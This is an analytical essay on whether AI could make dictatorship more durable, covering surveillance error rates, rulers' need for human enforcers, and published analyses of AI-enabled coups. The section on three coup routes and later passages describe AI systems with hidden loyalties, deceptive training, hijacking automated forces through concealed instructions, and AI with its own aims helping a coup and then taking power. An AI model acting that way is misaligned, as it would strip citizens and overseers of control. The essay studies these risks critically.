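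The burden grows quickly if the system runs more often, so an error rate means little without a figure for how often it runs. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag each day has a 97 per cent chance of at least one within a year, if each day's errors are independent. Real errors would fall more often on the same people, because a man who likes violent jokes will be flagged repeatedly while his quiet neighbour never is.

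The base-rate problem also largely disappears when a ruler looks for something common. If one adult in ten privately criticises the government, the same error rates give 99 correct flags for every nine false ones. Schneier's list of predicted searches includes both common and rare behaviour. It may be fairly easy to find everyone who is spreading a rumour or planning to attend a large demonstration, but it is much harder to find the few who will organise a revolt, some of whom may not yet know that they will. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect, when it filters content with predictable cues, and when it sorts leads for people to review. They object to using it to search through millions of ordinary citizens.

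### Whether a second check helps

A state can reduce false flags by checking flagged people again. If a second system with the same error rates examines the people the first one flagged, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the share of correct flags rises from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. A third such check raises it to 99 per cent. But each added check also misses about a thousand more real threats.

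| Independent checks | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Two | 98,010 | 99,990 | 50% | 1,990 |
| Three | 97,030 | 1,000 | 99% | 2,970 |

These checks would once have required a great many analysts, but now they cost very little. At list price, GPT-6 Astra could reread a day's words from all 10 million flagged people for about $1.3 million, or a month's words, in short pieces, for about $39 million. More processing can also lower the error rates that go into the formula, though the formula itself stays the same. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events".

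It is difficult to make the systems' errors independent. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake about a sarcastic message, and a third may make it too. If the second system makes exactly the mistakes of the first, the ruler pays twice and still has 10 million false flags. The errors of real systems would partly overlap, and the ruler may not know by how much.

Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either, since an officer with only a few seconds to approve a machine's choice adds hardly any information. Harari describes a dispute over Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. Some of his contacts told him that officers approved the targets with very little review, and others said that analysts checked all the relevant data. Harari doesn't know which account to believe, and suspects that practice varied as tolerance for false positives rose and fell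 during the war.

To measure the errors, a ruler would need to know which flagged people were dangerous. That is possible when police can verify a plot, but much harder when they arrest people before they have done anything. Bencherif describes how the reasoning can become circular. The algorithm flags someone as the likely organiser of a protest, the protest never takes place, and officials treat the flag as proof that it would have happened. The system then appears to be right every time, and nobody finds out whether the second check helped.

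### Opponents who change their behaviour

Error rates also go out of date, because a system learns from the behaviour of past dissidents and current ones can study what gave those people away. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people who turn to coded language, leave their phones at home or stop using electronic communication for anything sensitive. They compare this with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If half the real threats in the billion-person example learned to escape notice, the system would catch about 50,000 threats and still flag 10 million harmless people. The half that escaped would probably include the most careful organisers, whom the ruler most wants to find.

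Language models make some of these tricks less useful because they can often work out what a coded word means from context. Evasion also leaves traces. Schneier gives the example of two phones that approach each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. People who leave their phones at home are also easier to pick out if few others do the same.

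Hiding also makes it harder for a movement to grow. Bencherif argues that protest movements in Africa have begun when strangers became visible to one another. A group that trusts only old friends and meets only in person may survive for years without attracting a crowd. Such precautions therefore protect small conspiracies better than mass politics, an outcome most rulers can accept.

The calibration dilemma is therefore real, but smaller than Anastasopoulos and Lian claim. It is most serious when the state is looking for rare, careful opponents it does not already suspect. Cheap checks make it much less serious when opponents are numerous, talkative or already on file. AI's errors should in any case be compared with those of human police, since Schneier is right that people also miss important things and get others wrong. Secret police who relied on gossip from informers must have made many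 mistakes, and some of the regimes they served lasted for decades.

### Fear without accuracy

Some rulers may not care much whether the flags are right. They may want to make people afraid to act, and a system can do that even if it is wrong about nearly everyone it accuses. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. The inmates could never tell when he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always were. A government that exaggerates the power of its AI can similarly frighten people it cannot watch.

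The error rates in the billion-person example would suit such a ruler. If the police punished everyone the system flagged, about 99 in every 100 people punished would have done nothing. But plotting would still raise a person's risk of punishment from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so each citizen would have a strong reason to stay out of politics. Fear stops deterring people only when obedience offers little protection, which could happen if the system scanned people daily and made new mistakes each time.

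A July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security argues that chilling effects are often the purpose of surveillance systems. It quotes Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, as saying, "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." The essay draws on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which identifies four things that make people censor themselves and that reinforce one another: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. People who are uncertain what triggers a flag will avoid anything that might, including things the state never meant to forbid, so a somewhat unreliable system could frighten them more than a precise one.

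This kind of fear would harm a democracy too. The same essay gives the examples of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use, which many people came to accept while both were still illegal. That could happen only because some people broke the law and others saw that it did little harm. If every violation were punished immediately, a society would have much less chance to discover that one of its laws was wrong.

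This fear also causes resentment. In the example, the police punish 10 million harmless people, who have relatives and friends and may reasonably conclude that loyalty did not protect them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once everyone knows how often the system errs, because fear then turns quickly into anger. They also note that frightened citizens pretend to be loyal, which hides the resentment from the ruler. Nobody has measured how many wrongful punishments a population will tolerate, though the number surely depends on whether the penalty is a small fine or a year in prison.

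Harari and his critics draw opposite lessons from Iran, where the state uses cameras to find women who go without the compulsory headscarf. Harari sees this as an early example of the future he fears, because a camera can recognise a woman in her own car and the state can confiscate the car as punishment. The cameras don't have to predict anything, because the offence is visible. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that women kept defying the rule anyway, and that the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. By their account, the regime survived because it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

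## Whether rulers would still need people to enforce their orders

Iran's government needed people who were willing to shoot, and the main theoretical argument that AI poses a new kind of threat starts from that need. A ruler who replaces every informer with software can still fall if the soldiers stay in their barracks, so the argument depends on whether advanced AI could also replace the soldiers and the officials who pass on the orders.

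### Guards, helpers and consent

Hume argued in the 1740s that rulers depend on willing enforcers. In his essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, he asked how a few people can so easily govern a great many who are always stronger. His answer was opinion, meaning that people obey because they think the government benefits them or has a right to rule. He argued that fear strengthens a government but cannot create one, because a tyrant's own strength is limited and he needs other people to make him frightening.

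Hume thought a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive ordinary subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". This was hard even with Egypt's mamluks, slave soldiers whom sultans bought abroad as boys so that they would have no local ties. In 1250 they overthrew the dynasty that owned them. Rome's praetorian guards murdered several of the emperors they were supposed to protect.

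In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) extended the point from the guards to the whole society. He traced a ruler's power to authority, people, skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish, and argued that all six depend on cooperation. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay, calls this the consent theory of power and explains that passive acquiescence counts as consent. Sharp also held that the more closely rulers control people, the more helpers they need. This fits the Stasi well but not machine surveillance.

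Sharp accepted that loyal police and soldiers can punish everyone else. A ruler with enough of them can survive widespread disobedience, so the minimum a ruler needs is what Hume's narrower claim describes, people willing to guard the ruler. The strongest version of the argument that AI poses a new kind of threat is that it could remove even the need for these guards.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, identifies two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. They can also overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others do it. The threat of overthrow works even when nobody disobeys, because a ruler who fears his own army will avoid giving some orders. The paper predicts that automation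 will weaken both restraints.

### How many people have to keep quiet

A plot to seize power needs a certain number of people to take part without exposing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally before or without releasing them, notes that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might manage alone. If each person independently refuses or leaks with the same probability, a short formula shows why the number matters so much:

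chance that nobody refuses or leaks = (1 − chance that one person does) ^ number of people

| People needed | If each refuses or leaks with probability 1% | If each refuses or leaks with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

If each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a plot among ten people usually stays secret, while one among 500 almost never does. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but larger plots are harder to keep secret whatever the exact chance.

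But people don't decide independently. They hear the same order, read the same news and watch one another for signs of doubt. Suppose nobody objects to nine orders in ten because they look routine, while the tenth is so shocking that each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent. But an order that needs 500 people then has about a 90 per cent chance of going through without anyone refusing or leaking it, compared with 0.7 per cent if they decided independently. When people do resist, about 50 of them do so together, instead of about five.

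A single leak can expose a secret plot, but a single refusal hardly ever stops open repression, which fails when refusal spreads. If five soldiers out of 500 won't fire on a crowd, their commander can arrest them and carry on with the rest. Sharp similarly argued that a united government can deal with citizens one by one if they have no organisation of their own.

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik's 2012 study of how dictators keep and lose power, describes the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in December 1989. His government called a rally in Bucharest, and a crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests broke out across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

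An important objection to the whole argument is that soldiers often do obey. Iran's government found enough willing people, partly by using foreign militias, much as the sultans relied on mamluks with no local ties. If human enforcers usually carry out brutal orders, machines that always do would remove a check that was already unreliable. But an unreliable check can still matter a great deal, because a dictator may face only one or two truly dangerous crises in his career and cannot know beforehand whether his troops will obey.

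Machines would change that uncertainty. Five hundred robots running the same AI model are closer to one decision-maker than to 500, and they don't discuss orders with each other. A ruler could also find out in advance how they would respond, whereas asking a colonel whether he would join a coup is dangerous. But relying on one model could also work against the ruler, because if it refused an order, every robot might refuse at once.

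### Officials who stay but lose their cover

A ruler can gain a similar advantage without replacing anyone. The table shows that making each person ten times less likely to leak helps about as much as needing a tenth as many people.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to civil servants, though without the arithmetic. Officials can resist abuses of power by delaying, leaking or declining to cooperate, because politicians don't fully know what officials believe or how they behave. A tax inspector who loses a file on purpose looks much like one who loses it by accident. Nagawa argues that AI is closing this gap in knowledge, as states collect more data on their own staff and software merges records once kept in separate systems. A leader can then find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

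The civil service is an easier target for AI monitoring than the general population. The state already holds its employees' messages, access logs and work records, and it can punish them without an arrest by blocking a promotion. False alarms would also be a smaller problem than in a search for rare plotters, because an unpopular government may have many officials who dislike it. Officials would still have some defences. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that bureaucrats and party loyalists have reasons to manipulate the measures such monitoring relies on. For example, an official who knows that the software counts completed files can complete the harmless ones first.

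Nagawa's argument is in some ways more pressing than the one about robot soldiers, because it requires only software that can read and connect records. It also supports the less dramatic conclusion that AI would make refusing orders riskier, but rulers would still need officials. Rulers have always spied on their own staff, and an official who accepts the risk can still refuse.

### Amodei's four tools

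Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. He thinks AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limit. He is writing about "powerful AI," which he describes as a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be more capable than the software in Nagawa's argument, but Amodei thinks it may be only a year or two away.

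Amodei's four tools affect enforcers in different ways. Fully autonomous weapons would replace them. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. AI surveillance would replace informers and could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so. Propaganda would still rely on people to act, but would change what they want to do. An AI companion that had known a soldier for years might persuade him to fire, and the ruler would still be leading his guards by their opinion, as Hume said he must. AI advice on strategy, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", would help a ruler combine the other tools.

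Of these, only the weapons completely remove the need for willing enforcers. Amodei claims that AI propaganda could essentially brainwash many or most people, which would be a far larger effect than any in the historical record. Even a government with a monopoly of radio moved only a few percentage points of the vote. He bases his claim on the strong attachments people already form to chatbots, which are suggestive but don't show that a government could use those attachments for political ends.

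He ranks the actors he fears by how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.
2. Democracies that compete in AI, which have legitimate military uses for these tools but could turn them on their own citizens.
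3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines even though they can't build the leading models.
4. AI companies, which have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

The second entry is the most relevant to a society that is still free. Democracies have safeguards against their armed forces and intelligence services being used on their own people, and Amodei worries that tools which need very few operators could bypass them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

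He also answers several objections. Nuclear weapons might deter an AI-equipped conqueror, but he thinks AI could perhaps locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Countries could build defences against drones, hacking and propaganda, but in his view only with AI of comparable strength, so they would depend on a balance of power. That balance might not last if the country with the leading AI uses it to help build a successor and pulls further ahead. Even if it did last, the world could divide into autocratic blocs that cannot conquer one another and whose people have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

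Orwell made nearly the same prediction about the atomic bomb, a weapon that no government could use to put down revolts in its own cities. Armed drones don't have that drawback, but Amodei's prediction depends on drones and AI far better than any army had when he wrote. He acknowledged that the war in Ukraine did not yet involve fully autonomous drones.

### Three routes to a coup with few people

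Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how someone might avoid relying on human enforcers. It covers coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, in democracies as well as autocracies. It says that all the risks it describes depend on AI much more advanced than existed when it was published. Such AI would have skills such as weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

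The most direct route is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or small group above the law. Forethought does not think this would happen by default, because there would be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. It expects the failure to come gradually. In one scenario, an army fears that a rival will automate first and starts to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The head of state, who is formally its commander, insists that the robots obey his orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. One day he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

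An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while serving somebody else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, particularly if AI systems had replaced the employees who might notice. It also worries that one generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. In 2025, researchers could train AI systems to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Detection will improve along with deception, so it isn't clear which side will gain. An outside auditor would struggle if the company had far better AI than the auditor, or withheld the records needed for a proper check.

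The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI systems, which a few people could use for strategy, hacking or weapons development while everyone else relied on much weaker ones. Rising costs may leave only a few companies, or one government project, able to build the best models, and AI may replace most of the researchers within each who now need access to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that governments know little about the systems companies use internally, which would allow a group to act quickly and in secret. The group could take over other people's machines or build its own, so this route doesn't require a government to have automated its army first.

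The routes reinforce one another. An AI workforce that obeys a chief executive could help him give later systems a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the best AI would make that loyalty harder for others to find. Forethought differs from Amodei on the threat from AI companies. He places them fourth among the actors he fears, while Davidson and his co-authors name the companies' leaders alongside heads of state and generals. Amodei's reason is that companies lack the machinery of a state, which is fair for now but becomes weaker if a government buys that machinery from one of them.

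An army would not have to be fully automated for its automated units to attempt a coup. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But in a partly automated army, the human soldiers could still choose to intervene. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If most of the army were still human, a dozen automated units could start a coup by seizing the capital more easily than they could finish it, because the outcome would depend heavily on whether the other units believed the coup would succeed.

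These possibilities were also still some way from being put into practice in 2026. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* observed that the most advanced AI systems had not yet transformed how the American executive branch works.

### Whether other people would still hold a veto

Machines need electricity, spare parts, software updates and people who know how to repair them, so a ruler who dismissed his soldiers might come to depend on technicians. But technicians would be a weaker check on him than soldiers. A mechanic who replaces a drone's battery may never learn what the drone did, whereas a soldier has to look at the person he is about to shoot. A strike by mechanics would also take longer to have an effect, because the machines would go on working until they broke, while soldiers who refuse orders can stop repression that afternoon. Forethought expects robots eventually to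 do the physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, although it concedes that matching people at every task would take significant technical progress.

The supply of chips is a stronger check, at least for now. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Most governments could not replace their AI hardware without foreign help. But the power to refuse a ruler chips lies with foreign companies and governments, which may not care what he does at home. He could also stockpile chips before anyone had a reason to refuse him.

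AI companies can refuse as well. Anthropic would not let the American government use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes how the Department of Defense responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic's refusal looks like the withdrawal of cooperation Sharp describes, with a company in place of the soldiers, but the response shows that a government can make refusal expensive for the company.

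Whether several suppliers restrain a ruler depends on how many he needs. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If any one of them can provide the whole system, he has about a 67 per cent chance of finding one that agrees. If he needs all five, his chance is 0.03 per cent. Competition between companies therefore helps him unless somebody has deliberately divided the system among them. That is why Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent projects, so that no single supplier's machines would be enough for a coup.

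Designers could also build AI that refuses unlawful orders. In principle this could be a better safeguard than a human conscience, since a machine has no family to threaten and no career to protect. But it is hard to decide which orders are unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side, and people who want a machine to obey can use other AI systems to write a convincing legal justification. Commanders may also distrust a weapon that makes its own judgements. Forethought noted in 2025 that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

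A machine that refuses a ruler's orders is little use if the ruler can retrain it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human being), considers a system that would protect democracy even against the people who made it. The drawback, which the post acknowledges, is that nobody could correct a mistake in the system's design. The only alternative it offers is a slow development in which many people control AI and no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the last. Some readers replied that several superintelligences might keep one another in check. Another pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, did not use it to take over. But the bomb needed thousands of people to build and an air force to deliver, and AI might remove that dependence on other people,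 which weakens the comparison.

### How autocrats have lost power

If AI made enforcers replaceable, the effect on a regime's survival would depend on how regimes usually end. Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who left through natural death, elections, votes by a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish what happened to 303 of the 316.

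| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not the army was involved, so he includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders are still the most common cause of removal when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

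The figures suggest that a dictator has more to fear from his own circle than from crowds. They also understate how much rulers depend on willing enforcers, because an uprising may succeed only when the army stops shooting, as it did in Romania. If loyal machines could protect a ruler from both insiders and crowds, they would prevent the kinds of overthrow that removed 267 of the 303 leaders (88 per cent). But 88 per cent of future dictators would not necessarily rule until they died, because a leader who survives one threat is exposed to the others for longer.

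Fewer coups would not always reduce freedom, because a palace coup usually replaces one autocrat with another. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, for example, took power in Tunisia by removing his predecessor in 1987. But the possibility of a coup restrains a dictator. Svolik argues that no independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so only their threat to replace him stops him from taking ever more power at their expense.

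Some rulers escaped that threat long before AI. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and his examples include Stalin after the purges, Saddam Hussein, Fidel Castro and Muammar Qaddafi. Such rulers are rare because they have to win several struggles in a row with their allies. This history partly supports the accelerant claim, because AI would make an existing kind of dictatorship easier to reach. But these rulers' power still had limits. A foreign army removed Saddam, an uprising overthrew Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Each also needed large numbers of police and soldiers below the inner circle, and advanced AI could replace those people too.

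Automation might also create new insiders who could overthrow a ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that a dictator could use robot forces to suppress uprisings, but warns that such forces could make coups more likely. Foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the machines or politicians already in office might seize control of the forces through hacking or concealed instructions. Unlike a general, who has to persuade other officers to join a coup, someone with technical control of an automated army might not have to persuade anyone.

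*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which a machine can only simulate. But a ruler needs his drones to obey reliably, whether or not they feel devoted to him. Reliability is still a serious problem. Amodei writes that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, even though he has commercial reasons to say otherwise. If a ruler dismissed his human guards and his machines then behaved strangely in a crisis, he would have no human force to fall back on. Forethought raises the worse possibility that AI with aims of its own might help somebody carry out a coup and later take power for itself.

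On this evidence, automation could make individual rulers less safe while making it harder for the population to restrain whoever is in charge. An automated army would obey a rival who took control of it.

### Whether such a regime could become permanent

Forethought expects a successful coup leader to keep automating. He could replace even his own supporters with loyal AI systems, and then he would no longer have to share power or spoils with anyone. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work, though that depends on how much the state still needs its citizens economically. In the extreme case, the leader could instruct AI systems to pursue his goals indefinitely.

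Stead and Hobbs explain more fully why such power might last. They call a case "extreme" only when a small group severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Rulers used to need a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, but AI could let one person rule without it. Stronger foreign rivals used to bring regimes down, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI might keep any rival from catching up. A society could also come to rely so heavily on the ruler's AI systems that it could not switch them off. Rulers die and public values change, but the values built into a machine could persist.

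Each of these mechanisms removes a different way a regime could fall, so it would need several of them together to be secure. A dictator with a perfectly loyal robot army could still lose a war, for example, and having no foreign rivals would not guarantee him control of his own AI systems.

There are no data on automated dictatorships, so estimates of the danger rely on judgement. Amodei says the odds of overcoming the risks of AI as a whole are good if people act decisively and carefully, but that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" within China. Forethought says the risk of extreme harm from AI-enabled coups is significant without intervention, but that countermeasures could make it very low. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* expects a dictatorship unless something unusual prevents it. Stead and Hobbs attach no probabilities to their scenarios.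 The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how capable AI will become, how quickly, and how many people will control it.

Of the limits on a ruler's power, death would be the hardest to remove. Machines that obey only him need instructions for when he dies. If he names an heir, he creates an insider who benefits from his death and may have different values. If he names nobody and leaves the machines to carry out his wishes, he has to trust them to interpret those wishes in circumstances he never foresaw, with no human able to correct them.

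## Whether states would still need their citizens' work, taxes and service

Citizens could lose influence over their government without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that states serve people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. If AI provided these instead, elections could continue while governments had less and less reason to care how people voted. This could happen without anyone planning it, because states would need their citizens less as companies, ministries and armies each replaced people with cheaper or more capable machines.

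### How citizens would lose their bargaining power

People influence a state explicitly, by voting or going to court, and implicitly, because the state can't run without them. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that the implicit kind may matter more. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs taxes has a reason to keep people willing to pay, since it can't use force on everybody all the time. This influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has been subject to it.

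In their account, the state's need for its citizens would disappear in steps. Companies replace workers with AI, which they can copy and run day and night. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, and the government comes to rely on taxing those owners. It then gains less from educating people and loses less when they strike. Rival states are automating too, so a government that keeps people in their jobs for the sake of democracy risks falling behind. Eventually the government can take away rights with little harm to itself. The shift in income would break a long pattern, since labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century.

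If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that the payments would come. He argues that with capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's production and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have no incentive to support a universal income, and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He also expects people to invest less in skills that machines may soon have, so workers could lose bargaining power before AI matched their abilities.

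A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how people might gradually lose that power. Suppose a government has an income of 100, and that by striking and withholding taxes, people can stop half of the part that depends on their work. The government can grant their demand, sit out the strike, or break it by force at a cost of 35. It chooses the cheapest option.

| Income that depends on citizens' work | Loss from a strike | Demand that costs 10 | Demand that costs 30 |
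|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | Granted | Granted |
| 50 | 25 | Granted | Refused |
| 15 | 7.5 | Refused | Refused |

People first lose the power to win expensive reforms, while half of the government's income still comes from their work. They could also lose the power to win either demand without any automation of the economy. If AI surveillance and policing cut the government's cost of breaking a strike from 35 to 5, it would refuse both demands in every row of the table.

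### War, taxes and the vote

Kulveit and his co-authors rely for their history on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers' need for their subjects' resources helped make states more responsive. Charles I of England fits the pattern. He governed without Parliament for eleven years by raising money in ways that did not need its consent, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

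Rulers have often taken the work, taxes and service they needed by force. Russian tsars taxed and conscripted serfs for generations without giving them a vote, and plantation owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Dependence gives people power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, and to do that they usually have to organise.

The link between mass armies and the vote is similarly loose. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, including soldiers as young as 19. But Japan, which introduced conscription in 1873, did not give men a general right to vote until 1925. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in an army. Switzerland conscripted its men but did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. The fate of the samurai supports the argument better. Carvalho notes that this privileged group lost its place in society once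 conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery could defeat Japan's best swordsmen.

Factories may have mattered as much as armies in giving citizens political power. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's argument that mass mobilisation is more likely, and harder to suppress, when manufacturing employs a larger share of workers. That would explain how workers became able to withhold their labour together, and why they could lose that power if automation emptied their workplaces. Kulveit and his co-authors give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. China has also educated its workforce but remains an autocracy. A state's dependence on its people seems to make concessions more likely without guaranteeing them.

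### Oil money and autocracy

States funded by oil are the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income comes from rents, such as payments for oil, instead of taxes on their citizens' work. People who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, according to Kulveit and his co-authors, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal.

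In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), a review of the evidence, the political scientist Michael Ross found robust support for the claims that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. Most of the early studies compared many countries over fairly short periods. Such comparisons can mislead, because a country with oil may also have a colonial past or old institutions that would have kept it autocratic anyway.

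In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) tried to remove the bias caused by permanent differences between countries by comparing each country with itself as its dependence on oil and minerals rose and fell. They found that dependence on oil or minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. In the published version (2011), they identify unmeasured permanent differences between countries as the most serious source of bias in earlier work. Their data run from 1800 to 2006.

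Andersen and Ross replied, and the dispute matters for AI because it is partly about who receives the money. In many poorer countries, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until governments took control of it around the 1970s. Data that start in 1800 therefore include many decades in which oil did little to reduce rulers' dependence on taxpayers, and averaging over those decades could hide a later effect. The two sides also emphasise different outcomes. Oil could help existing autocrats stay in power without turning any democracy into an autocracy.

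That combination seems the most plausible reading. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana among the countries that have benefited from their resources. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil. The evidence on oil is discouraging for people who already live under an autocrat, but mildly reassuring for citizens of an established democracy.

### How far AI revenue would resemble oil revenue

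Like an oil industry, an AI industry could employ few people while producing a large income that a government can tax through a handful of companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the paper overstates the harm that oil does when it describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have long spent oil money on jobs and subsidies for their citizens, but those citizens lack political power. This is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment, where people are well off but have little influence.

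AI could reduce a state's need for people more than oil wealth does. The Gulf monarchies can hire workers with oil money, but they still depend on foreign labourers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can leave or refuse. A state with sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do without most of them, because the machines would do the work.

Other differences favour citizens. An oil state can sell to foreigners, so it depends little on its own people's spending, whereas consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. A government that let its people fall into poverty would destroy much of the market for AI services, unless AI companies could earn enough by selling to one another, to the state or abroad.

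The location of AI companies may matter most. Oil-exporting states control the land their oil comes from, but Carvalho expects a few companies in the United States and China to dominate AI worldwide. Those companies might even be able to punish a country by cutting it off from essential systems. Most governments would then be more like oil importers than oil exporters, because they would lose the taxes on wages and have no large AI company at home to tax instead.

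### States that grow too strong or too weak

A government in that position might be unable to govern. Bullock and colleagues take this danger as seriously as the danger of a state that is too powerful. They expect AI to affect government through individual decisions, the structure of agencies and the ways citizens tell the government what they want.

Their example of the first channel is American tax enforcement. Simple software opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because it can handle their simple returns. These people are audited at a high rate, and the burden falls heavily on Black single mothers. More capable AI could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. It could also enforce every minor rule. In 2022 regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers do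 at empty junctions. Police officers can overlook this in human drivers, and much of the freedom people have in practice depends on such discretion. If many agencies used the same model, they could also all make the same bad judgement, and nobody can punish a machine for it.

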